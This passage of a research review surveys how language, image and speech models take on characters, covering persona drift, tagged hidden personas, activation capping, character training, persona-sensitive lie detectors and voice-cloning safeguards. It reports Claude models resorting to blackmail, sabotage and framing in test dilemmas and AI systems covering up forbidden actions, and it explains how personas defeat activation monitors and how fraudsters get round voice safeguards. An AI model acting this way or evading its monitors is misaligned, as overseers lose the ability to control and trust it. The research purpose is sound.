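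Some of that fall may come from the edits themselves, which included turning the head, adding sunglasses and zooming out. In the same paper, GPT-Image-2 scores 0.71 on larger faces but only 0.56 on small ones. With a system that stores a person's identity separately from the image model, GPT-Image-2 fell only from 0.79 to 0.70, so the edits alone probably don't explain the whole loss. But the researchers work for the company that sells this system and designed the test, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

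*ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) measured how much objects changed when no instruction mentioned them. After ten edits to real photographs by FLUX.2-klein-9B, an open model, these objects differed from the originals by 0.314 on a scale of visual difference. Training the model on sequences of its own edits reduced this to 0.203. During training, a second model judged each result against the original picture and all the instructions so far. The benefit disappeared when the second model was also given the previous picture, apparently because it treated accumulated damage as something to preserve.

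A simpler remedy is to show the editor the original picture at every step. This raised the score for leaving the rest of the picture unchanged from 3.85 to 4.08 out of 5, but lowered the score for following instructions from 3.38 to 2.80. A blue stool that an earlier edit had turned yellow became blue again. Showing the original evidently reverses wanted changes as well as errors. The couple might do better to combine their changes into one instruction and apply it to the first version of the watercolour.

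Drift also depends on what the model has to preserve. Dorfman and colleagues found that image quality held up over long sequences when each edit replaced both the subject and the background, because the model was drawing new content instead of recopying its earlier output.

### After the exemplar has left

Lim and colleagues tested this case directly in speech. After 30 seconds, they stopped VoXtream2 from attending to the voice prompt but let it attend to at least 16 seconds of its own speech in the same voice. Similarity fell from 0.73 to 0.23 within the next ten seconds and never recovered. The test covered only eight passages, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

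The model's own speech may still have contained enough information about the voice. Alania-2's voice drifted only modestly when each chunk took its voice from the end of the previous one. VoXtream2 always had a voice prompt in training, so it may never have learned to take the voice from anywhere else. Whether a voice outlasts its recording may therefore depend less on how much of it remains in the context than on whether the system uses what remains as a voice prompt.

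A trait can last longer in image generation. In FLUX.2, a style could remain after its reference was removed, once the prompt tokens had picked it up. The evidence for text is less direct, but the coin-toss experiments suggest that a model depends on rereading earlier examples. A corresponding test for a character would delete the keeper's sample replies after twenty rounds and leave only the model's own replies.

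### When a model's own output becomes the exemplar

The "make everything unchanged" experiment nearly isolates this feedback loop in images, because the model's own pictures are the only thing that enters the loop. The loop is harder to test in a conversation, because the user's messages also enter it.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate each other without a user for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They turned each answer into a vector and subtracted the average for its topic. When both debaters were copies of one model, the conversations started out alike but ended in a region characteristic of that model. This also happened when the models were not assigned the roles of supporter and opponent.

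When different models were paired, each tended to move towards the other's region, though not equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, which picked up habits such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. The comparison held the topics and roles fixed and changed only the partner, so it is good evidence that another speaker's text can act as an exemplar.

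The debates between copies are weaker evidence that a model imitates itself. Ko and Geiping mention a case Anthropic reported in 2025, where over 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made up largely of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy responds with a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. That is plausible, but the copies start with the same tendencies, so they could reach the same result without imitating each other.

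In the experiments of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, assigned characters faded as conversations went on. If self-imitation were the main influence, they should have grown stronger as their own replies accumulated. They may have faded because a practical question gets a slightly less characteristic reply, which then serves as an example for the next. The fine-tuned personas in *Point of Order* often became easier to recognise in later turns, which the paper attributes to the growing conversation looking more like the training data. To measure self-imitation directly, researchers could keep the user's messages, replace the keeper's earlier replies with neutral ones, and see how grumpy the next reply is.

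## What overrides an induced character

Assigned characters tend to fade on their own, but this can take a hundred rounds, which is too slow for a shop whose chatbot has started copying a page of insults. The shop could add polite replies to the context or tell the chatbot to stop. The model's developer can also limit how far the activations may move from the default assistant, or train a default character that is harder to displace.

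### Counter-examples

Berczi and colleagues tested ordinary assistant answers, like those in their experiment with tags, as counter-examples to their Hitler characters. Mixing these answers with facts about Hitler in the context slowed the change of identity.

They then tried the same thing on GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning it on 90 of the facts, which puts the character in the weights. They tested a copy of the model from each of five epochs (passes through the training data).

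| | After 2 epochs | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as Hitler without counter-examples | 71% | 99% |
| Share of the lost alignment that counter-examples recovered | 68% | 14% |

If fine-tuning had lowered the alignment score from 90 to 40, recovering 68 percent of the loss would raise it to 74, and recovering 14 percent would raise it only to 47.

The belief formula helps to explain why three more epochs matter so much. An increase from 71 to 99 percent raises the log odds from 0.9 to 4.6. If counter-examples subtract evidence at the rate in the earlier worked example, with $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, one counter-example would bring the first copy below even odds, while the second copy would need about 21. The real rates will differ, and the recovery figures measure alignment, not identity. But the researchers also explain the result by saying that fine-tuning shifts the prior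 that the counter-examples have to overcome.

In the copies from the first two epochs, the first four to eight counter-examples made the model more likely to identify as Hitler. The researchers think the question-and-answer format triggered what the model had learned in training before the content of the answers could take effect.

Format mattered even more when the model was fine-tuned to answer as Hitler only on tagged questions. Counter-examples with the tag cut the rate at which it answered tagged questions as Hitler from 60 percent to 0. The same kind of counter-examples without the tag raised that rate to 72 percent.

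Berczi and colleagues conclude that the model holds two beliefs, one about who answers tagged questions and one about who answers the rest. A tagged assistant answer contradicts the first belief, while an untagged one only confirms the second, since the training data already paired the tagged facts with ordinary answers.

Two fully separate beliefs would explain why untagged answers don't weaken the character, but not why it got stronger. The researchers suggest that the contrast with untagged answers strengthens the tagged character, perhaps by making it clearer that the tag matters. The rise could also be partly due to chance. If each figure comes from 100 answers, as in the main experiments, chance alone would produce a gap of 12 points or more about 7 percent of the time. The fall to zero is far too large for chance to explain.

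Someone who suspects a hidden character but doesn't know its tag could therefore add many normal answers without weakening the character at all. Researchers understand less about how contradictory examples interact within one prompt than about how a prompt interacts with training. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that earlier research concentrated on prompts that contradict what the model already knows.

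### When an instruction contradicts the context

Telling the model to drop an induced character takes less work than collecting counter-examples. However, most tests of conflicting prompts set one instruction against another and include no demonstrations. They still give some idea of which part of the context the model is likely to follow.

*IHEval* (2025) gave models formatting rules to follow over several turns of conversation. Moving the rules from the user's message to the system prompt lowered the average score only from 85.9 to 83.5, and adding an earlier turn of conversation lowered it to 79.6. Scores fell much more when the input contradicted the system prompt, and they fell further as more parts of the input did so. The hardest case was a contradiction in the user's current message, which lowered the score from 59.5 to 17.7. The models tested are now almost two years old, and newer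 ones may do better.

If examples work the same way, recent ones would have more influence than an old instruction. This would be consistent with the coin-toss experiments, in which later tosses counted for more. It would help the grieving customer get the cheerful chatbot to stop joking, but also help the customer who pastes in a page of insults change how it behaves.

An instruction's source and position don't fully determine whether a model follows it. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) gave a model conflicting language instructions for a blog post about a trip to Japan. When the system prompt required French and the user English, the model wrote in French. When the researchers swapped the two, it wrote a long passage in French and then drifted into English. Perhaps it started in French both times because that request stood out more in a prompt otherwise written in English, though two prompts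 can't establish that. When the researchers steered the model on the first prompt, it wrote in English that it could only respond in French.

The wording of the instructions could matter too. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) combines five wordings of the system's instruction with five of the user's. One system prompt describes the instruction as core to the model's identity, and another describes the configuration as locked. One user message claims that the system instructions have been updated. As a control, the researchers put both instructions in a single user message. Replacing the user's instruction with a page of sample replies would directly test examples against instructions.

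Until someone runs that test, the best evidence on demonstrated characters is indirect. Personascope measured adoption depth, partly through requests to step out of character, and found it much lower for a Voldemort created from examples than for one created by a system prompt. A character created from examples alone may therefore be fairly easy to dismiss. But examples and instructions mostly engage different attention heads, so an instruction to drop the character may not switch off the examples' influence, which could return a few turns later. Deleting the examples as well would be safer.

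### Limiting the activations

A developer who controls the running model can also act on its activations. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues used against drift, works along the Assistant Axis. At certain layers, it changes each activation $h$ as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $h\cdot v$ is the activation's position along it. The threshold $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed, so the "cap" is actually a lower limit. If the activation is below $\tau$, the formula moves it up to exactly $\tau$. Otherwise the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

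In the earlier example with two numbers per vector, only the first number affected the position along the axis, so $v=(1,0)$. With $\tau=2$, an answer at (−1, 5) is 3 units too low:

$$(-1,5)-(1,0)\cdot(-3)=(2,5)$$

An answer at (3, 1) is already above the threshold, so it stays where it is. The second number, which might represent the subject of the conversation, doesn't change in either case. Ordinary steering would have added the same amount to both answers, including the one that needed no correction.

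To set $\tau$, the researchers measured the positions along the axis of 912,000 answers that models gave as the assistant or in other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. The assistant's average answer also lies roughly there, so the cap holds the model near its usual position. Most role-play answers should lie further from the assistant's end of the axis than this, so the percentile is presumably counted from that end. Capping a single layer was not enough. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, all past the middle of the network.

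The main test used 1,100 prompts that gave the model a persona likely to go along with a harmful request. The three models in the study gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when the researchers asked the questions without a persona. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama. Even with that large improvement, a 60 percent cut from rates like these would leave harmful answers to roughly 26 to 35 percent of the prompts.

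Capping didn't lower performance on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. However, the researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and chose the best by these same tests, so results on new prompts could be somewhat worse. They also replayed several troubling conversations with the chosen settings. In one, Qwen had told a user whose family was worried about them that they were "touching the edges of something real". With capping, it gave a more measured answer and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

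The evidence for capping comes from only two open models, both without reasoning turned on and neither at the frontier even when the study appeared. Capping also requires access to the activations. A company that runs an open model or trained its own can use it, but a shop that rents a chatbot over the internet can't unless the provider offers it. To protect the lighthouse keeper character, the shop would also need a different axis, because this one only pulls the model back towards the standard assistant.

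### Training a sturdier character

Developers can instead train the intended character into the model's weights. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the goal as a stable base persona underneath every conversation, and says that public research had barely explored the method as of mid-2026. AI companies have used it for longer but haven't disclosed the full details.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version and compared it with prompting and steering. They gave three small models 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a poetic one, a loving one and a malicious one. The training has three steps:

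1. The researchers write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers many prompts in character, and the small model answers the same prompts normally. Training makes answers like the first kind more probable and answers like the second kind less so.
3. The small model, now partly in character, writes 10,000 reflections on itself and 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers then train it on these texts, which add details that the constitution leaves out.

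To test how well the characters persisted, the researchers added one of eight instructions to 500 prompts, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and respond as its real self. A classifier then tried to recognise the character from the answer. Characters set by a system prompt often reverted to the ordinary assistant. Those produced by steering persisted much better in Llama and Gemma, but poorly in Qwen. Trained characters had the highest average recognition rate across the models.

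In another test, the original model wrote an ordinary assistant reply, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. The ordinary reply acts as an example of the default assistant, so the test compares the influence of one example with that of the trained weights. The first two rows of the table show how well the classifier recognised the trained character in the second reply, where 1 is perfect. The other rows show how often an AI judge found the fully trained model more coherent than the alternative.

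| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character recognised, without the self-written texts | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Character recognised, with the self-written texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

The self-written texts clearly helped the characters persist after one contrary reply, but this result doesn't show how well they would persist after thirty. The coherence scores are weaker evidence because GLM 4.5 Air was both the judge and the teacher, so it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own. In Gemma, the advantage over prompting was also about as large as its margin of error.

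Maiya and colleagues report that the training had little or no effect on general ability, except with the malicious character, which was meant to give subtly wrong advice. That reading is slightly generous, because with the two benign characters they tested, Qwen lost about 7 points on a test of truthfulness and gained more than 10 on a test of common-sense reasoning. The training evidently changed more than the model's manner, although the averages don't hide any severe loss of ability.

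These experiments made unusual characters resistant to the default assistant. The same training might also help a developer make the default resistant to other characters, though this is an inference. It fits the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted Voldemort much better than the other two models did. But the method can protect harmful characters too. The malicious assistant was one of the 11, and the fine-tuned Hitler was hardest to displace after the most training.

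### How far the training carries over

A trained character is good protection only if it carries over to situations the training didn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas. In their main test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a goal it could reach through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did one of these 22 percent of the time.

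Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the training examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3 percent, and nearly three times as much of this data brought it to about 1 percent. A much smaller and quite different dataset, in which users face ethical dilemmas and Claude advises them, produced the same improvement. The quality of the advice was essential, because training on Claude's answers before it rewrote them to fit its constitution, the document that sets out its intended character, gave a rate of 19 percent.

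The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment, whereas training on imitations of the test had mainly improved results on the test itself. Good behaviour alone seems to be weak evidence about character, because many kinds of assistant might decline to blackmail an engineer on any one occasion. An assistant's reasons for declining help narrow down which kind it is.

In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though many of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

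Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less encouraging assessment from the same company. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He adds that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

The two accounts agree more than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training carried over badly, and they present their successes as exceptions that took many attempts to find. They measured them on a few tests, mostly with older and smaller Claude models. Lindsey wrote seven months later about a company's training in general. His assessment is probably the better guide to what a developer should expect from a new round of character training, while the results from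 Kutasov and colleagues are probably the better guide to what the best methods can achieve.

Kutasov and colleagues also report two signs that the character doesn't fully determine the model's behavior. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. And after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, a difference that remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. The effect of the name is more worrying for anyone relying on training as protection, because a prompt that first gives the model another identity, for instance through examples, may avoid much of the training's effect.

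OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports results that make the benefit of documents less certain. Training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it less aligned in situations close to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. In realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AIs.

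The disagreement may come from the later training. Anthropic's reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas reasoning training mostly rewards something other than harmlessness. The documents also differed, and neither company tested the other's.

Documents may matter most by changing what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts about their intended values before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which texts came first. This fits the persona selection model, in which the texts change which characters are plausible and the examples then select among them.

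### What resistance costs

Users sometimes want a model to leave its default character, for example to play a grumpy lighthouse keeper. The Assistant Axis can't distinguish a welcome character from an unwelcome one, because it measures only distance from the assistant. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far away, though the demon led to more harmful answers, so a cap on that distance restrains both. Requests for a particular author's voice also moved the models away from the assistant, so the cap would probably also restrain a model when a novelist asks for a rougher, more ironic chapter.

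The chapter would probably be worse, but how much worse is unknown, because none of the four benchmarks for capping involved fiction or role-play, and Maiya and colleagues left creative writing for later studies. The default assistant's style already seems to interfere when chat models imitate famous authors from samples, and training that anchors it more firmly could make this worse.

A character may lose less of its manner than of its conduct. With capping, Qwen still accepted the role of an insider-information broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. In an example from Maiya and colleagues, five trained characters all declined to say where to buy steroids, and the sarcastic one did so by joking that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. So a model can apparently refuse such requests and still sound like the character,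 at least in these cases.

A character that is hard to override can also be bad for the people who talk to it. In the test of character depth, a character scored well if it persisted after a request for a natural, sincere answer. If a shop trained its chatbot to be cheerful in this way, a customer whose parent had died would make that same request, and the chatbot would keep joking. A fairer test would include both attempts to corrupt a character and ordinary requests to change tone, and would count it as a failure when the model resists the ordinary requests.

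## Detecting and blocking unwanted identities

Activation capping and character training affect every conversation, whereas a monitor acts only when a chatbot seems to have taken on a character it shouldn't have. The developer can then end the chat, regenerate the reply or ask a person to read it. Speech companies have a similar problem, because a model that can clone the grandmother's voice for her family can also clone it for a fraudster.

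### Reading a character from activations

A monitor can use the same kind of direction as steering, but measures the activations instead of changing them. Lu and colleagues built directions for 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic". For each trait, a language model wrote five pairs of system prompts, each with one prompt encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The researchers then subtracted averages, as for steering, and dropped traits that the prompts failed to bring out clearly.

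The monitor then projects the current activation $h$ onto the direction $d$ and compares the result with a threshold $\tau$:

$$s=h\cdot d,\qquad \text{alarm if } s>\tau$$

If $d=(0.6,\,0.8)$, a reply at (2, 1) scores 2.0 and a reply at (1, 4) scores 3.8, so with a threshold of 3 only the second triggers the alarm. A linear probe works the same way, except that it learns its direction from labelled examples and adds a constant. Anthropic suggests monitoring the Assistant Axis to detect when a model starts to drift towards another character. On that axis, a score that falls too low would trigger the alarm.

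The threshold trades off false alarms against misses. The table shows an invented case with 10,000 conversations, 100 of which contain the unwanted character.

| Threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Higher | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% |

With the lower threshold, the monitor wrongly flags only 5 percent of ordinary conversations, but ordinary conversations are so common that most of its alarms are false. That may be acceptable if an alarm just makes the chatbot rewrite its reply, but not if it closes the customer's account.

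Researchers often compare monitors using AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. For a lie detector, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true answer gets a more honest score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0 means the detector always scores the false answer as more honest.

### When the character changes the signal

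Developers usually build these monitors on the default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* recomputed trait directions while models played prompted personas, and found that the same trait, such as assertiveness, was encoded differently under different personas. Probe performance and the effects of steering varied with these differences. A monitor may therefore become less reliable when developers most need it, as the model moves away from the assistant.

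Lie detectors show how large the problem can be. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to have three models (27 to 70 billion parameters) take on 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For about 100 questions per character, they collected a false answer from the character and a true one from the default assistant, 8,916 responses in total. They then tested eight probes from earlier work.

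At first they kept each answer with the system prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. They then put both answers under the character's prompt, which removed this clue. The table shows the AUROC for four of the earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt |
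|---|---|---|
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| New probe: simple facts, plus prompts that demand wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Many of the earlier probes seem to have learned to detect obedience as well as truth. In another test, the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right answer broke it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they tended to rate the wrong answer as more honest. A flat-earther persona that denies the Earth is round is also following the system prompt. The new probe avoids this mistake because its training included prompts that required wrong answers, and it scored at least 0.9 on all three models.

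These scores don't show that one threshold would work for every character, because the researchers calculated the AUROC separately for each character and then averaged the results. A persona prompt can shift all the activations. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies three modes of sycophancy, found such a large constant shift that it also reported results after separately rescaling the activations with persona prompts and those without. In the earlier example, a character that added 2 to every score would raise the harmless reply from 2.0 to 4.0 and cause a false alarm.

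The direction itself can also change. In the same study, the directions for the modes of sycophancy with and without a persona prompt had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 to 0.12. At 0.1, a change of 10 units along the new direction moves the score on the old one by 1 unit, so a monitor built with the old direction would mostly miss that change. The information about the modes was still there, since a probe trained without persona prompts could separate all three almost perfectly.

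A conversation can reverse the signal that a monitor relies on. Lampinen, Li and colleagues found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's representations that separated true answers from false ones (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). They replayed conversations in which a model discussed its own consciousness or ended up describing itself as a god. True and false answers to questions about those subjects then switched sides. Answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were, so a developer who tested a monitor using this direction with general knowledge questions would wrongly conclude that it still worked.

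A conversation scripted by another model had a similar effect to one the model wrote itself. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. This suggests that the change comes from the role the conversation gives the model, not just from its subject.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in preferences. They trained a probe to predict which of two tasks a model would choose. On the default Gemma 3 27B, the probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, it scored harmful tasks 1.15 points above harmless ones. The probe was apparently measuring the current persona's preferences, so a monitor that treated high scores as a sign of good intentions would misread an evil persona's preference for harmful tasks.

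The probe still worked to some extent under other prompted personas. The evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's preferences. Probes also transferred between characters fine-tuned into Llama 3.1 8B, but essentially not at all, in either direction, between the default Qwen 3.5 122B and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist.

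In another study, Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned 30 models to play characters and trained a new truth probe on each. The new probes pointed in almost the same direction as the original, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97. The researchers trained them on plain statements rather than conversations in character, so this result doesn't rule out a reversal during role-play. The two studies also differ in their models, their characters and what their probes measure.

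A developer should therefore train and test a monitor on many characters, and set its threshold using all of them. Some of those characters should come from sample replies, because these studies created their characters by other means, and examples and instructions mostly engage different attention heads. Developers could also use the Assistant Axis to judge when other monitors are less reliable. If a model has moved far along the axis, a reassuring score from a lie detector deserves less trust.

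### The GPT-4o voice case

In its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI reported that its speech model had, in rare cases during testing, answered in a voice like the user's. In a recording OpenAI released, the model, which had not been asked to imitate anyone, suddenly shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's.

The way VALL-E works suggests an explanation. A model that predicts the next piece of sound can continue any voice in its context, and in a spoken conversation the context contains both the user's voice and the assistant's. If the model misidentifies whose turn it is, the user's speech can act as a voice prompt. Something similar may happen in text when chatbots pick up a user's writing style, though hearing a copied voice is much more alarming.

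OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices made with voice actors. It also added a separate classifier that compared the speech with the selected voice during generation and stopped the output if they didn't match. In the company's own tests, this classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision in English was 0.96, so about one alarm in 25 was false.

A check like this suits an assistant with a few approved voices, but a cloning service is supposed to produce voices that aren't on any list, so it can ask for consent instead. Microsoft, for example, has required a recording of the speaker agreeing to the cloning. Video services can use a similar check for faces. When OpenAI launched its Sora app in 2025, people who wanted to appear in videos first had to record themselves, and they could then choose who could use their likeness. These rules make impersonation harder,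 but they would also stop a family from cloning the voice of a grandmother who died before she could consent.

### Making a model forget a voice

Someone may also want to prevent a speech model from copying their voice. Removing their recordings from the training data hardly helps, because these models can clone voices that weren't in that data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* using VoiceBox, an infilling system like F5-TTS. They retrained it from scratch without ten chosen speakers, and its output's similarity to those speakers fell only from 0.708 to 0.687.

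They therefore trained the original model to respond to a listed speaker's recording with a random voice. A fixed disguise would be less safe. If the model always raised the pitch, for instance, someone could lower it again and recover the original voice. Kim and colleagues tried two ways of providing the random voices:

- **Sample-guided unlearning** joins a recording of a listed speaker to a recording of someone else. It hides the whole of the other person's part and trains the model to restore it. The model learns to follow a listed voice with a different one, but it gets less practice at filling gaps that have speech on both sides.
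- **Teacher-guided unlearning** has a copy of the original model read the text without a voice prompt. The voice then depends on the random noise from which generation starts. The new model learns to produce this speech even when its prompt is a recording of a listed speaker.

The goal of the teacher-guided method is

$$\theta^-(x^f,y)\approx\theta(y)$$

where $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta^-$ is the new one, $x^f$ is the listed speaker's recording and $y$ is the text. During the same training, both methods also practise ordinary cloning with recordings of everyone else.

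To measure randomness, the researchers compared each output of the new model with speech that the original model generated without a voice prompt. They converted the two speaker embeddings into probability distributions, $P_i$ and $Q_i$, and calculated

$$\text{spk-ZRF}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{JSD}(P_i,Q_i)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A score close to 1 should therefore mean that the new model's voices are about as random as those the original model produces without a prompt.

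| Model | Similarity to listed speakers | Similarity to other speakers | Word errors, other speakers | Randomness for listed speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 0.846 |
| Retrained without listed speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.3% | 0.846 |
| Sample-guided | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.6% | 0.866 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.5% | 0.871 |

The similarity scores show that both methods worked on the listed speakers. Real recordings of two different people averaged 0.09, and a quarter of such pairs scored above 0.17. Listeners rated the teacher-guided model 1.28 out of 5 for similarity to the listed speakers, compared with 4.44 for the original model.

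The randomness scores are less convincing because they range only from 0.846 to 0.871 in the table. The measure also compares outputs one pair at a time, so a model that always used the same average-sounding voice could score well. A plot of the speaker embeddings is better evidence because it shows that the voices generated for different listed speakers are thoroughly mixed.

How much blocking a voice affects other people depends heavily on the method. Similarity to speakers who weren't on the list fell by about 3 percent with teacher guidance and 19 percent with sample guidance. Even for recordings with a similarity above 0.40 to a listed voice, the teacher-guided model scored 0.622, compared with 0.637 for the original model and 0.411 for the sample-guided model. So if a company used teacher guidance to block the grandmother's voice, her daughter could probably still use the service. The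 teacher-guided model was also slightly worse than the original at repairing noisy recordings, and the speech it generated without a voice prompt was slightly less varied.

### Blocking a voice during generation

Retraining a model for every request takes a lot of computation. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, by Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), describes TruS, which steers F5-TTS away from a listed voice during generation and needs only one recording of the speaker. TruS computes a direction for the speaker by subtracting the average activations of 30 other speakers from the listed speaker's activations. It then removes this direction from the activations much as Xie and colleagues removed emotion, but with a strength of 1.2 instead of 2.5. TruS skips the layers where the listed voice is most like the average, and in the remaining layers it steers only at the steps where the two differ more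 than usual.

Lee and colleagues also applied both of Kim's methods to F5-TTS. The training times are for two graphics processors.

| Method | Similarity to listed speakers | Similarity to other speakers | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original F5-TTS | 0.657 | 0.678 | None |
| Sample-guided | 0.106 | 0.290 | 48 hours |
| Teacher-guided | 0.510 | 0.549 | 430 hours |
| TruS | 0.477 | 0.678 | None |

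TruS also worked on speakers who weren't in the training data, lowering similarity from 0.668 to 0.488, although the word error rate rose from 2.03 to 3.26 percent. In a test with emotional speech, it preserved the emotion almost completely. But 0.488 is still far above the similarity Kim and colleagues measured between two different people. The two studies may not use the same scale, but TruS probably weakens the resemblance without removing it. We would need a listening test to find out whether the grandmother's family would still recognise her.

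TruS appears not to degrade other speakers' voices because it is switched off for them, and the table repeats the original model's score. In practice, the service has to recognise recordings of listed speakers. If it mistakes the daughter for her mother, it will distort the daughter's voice, and if it fails to recognise a noisy recording of the mother, it will clone her voice as usual. The comparison leaves out both kinds of error.

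Both of Kim and colleagues' methods worked on a speaker outside the training data, reducing similarity from 0.678 to below 0.19. This contradicts Lee and colleagues' claim that the older methods can't handle such speakers. The advantage of TruS is instead that it needs no training for a new request. The teacher-guided method also did much worse in Lee's comparison than in Kim's, perhaps because F5-TTS differs from VoiceBox or because the new version of the method wasn't as well tuned.

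### How the safeguards fail

A list of blocked voices protects only the people on it. A fraudster who wants to trick a family out of money will probably clone the voice of a relative who isn't on the list. Asking for consent before every cloning covers that relative too, but the service must then verify that the person giving consent is the person in the recording.

An activation monitor can detect a character that nobody listed, as long as the direction it measures still works when the model adopts that character. Like activation capping, it requires access to the running model, so the shop that rents its chatbot would have to check finished replies instead, perhaps with another language model. The shop can hold each reply until the check is complete, so the customer needn't see a bad one. Live speech leaves less time to check. A classifier needs a sample of the voice to identify it, so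 the user may briefly hear the wrong voice before the system stops.

Someone who runs an open speech model on their own computer can skip the consent form, remove the output check and switch off TruS. Unlearning is harder to undo because it changes the model's weights. Kim and colleagues tested this by training the teacher-guided model again on the ten listed speakers. With 15 minutes of speech from each, similarity to them returned to 0.735, though the model became poor at cloning anyone else. With one minute each, similarity stayed at 0.162. Unlearning therefore protects that one model well, but a fraudster with a minute of the grandmother's speech could use another model that never unlearned her voice.
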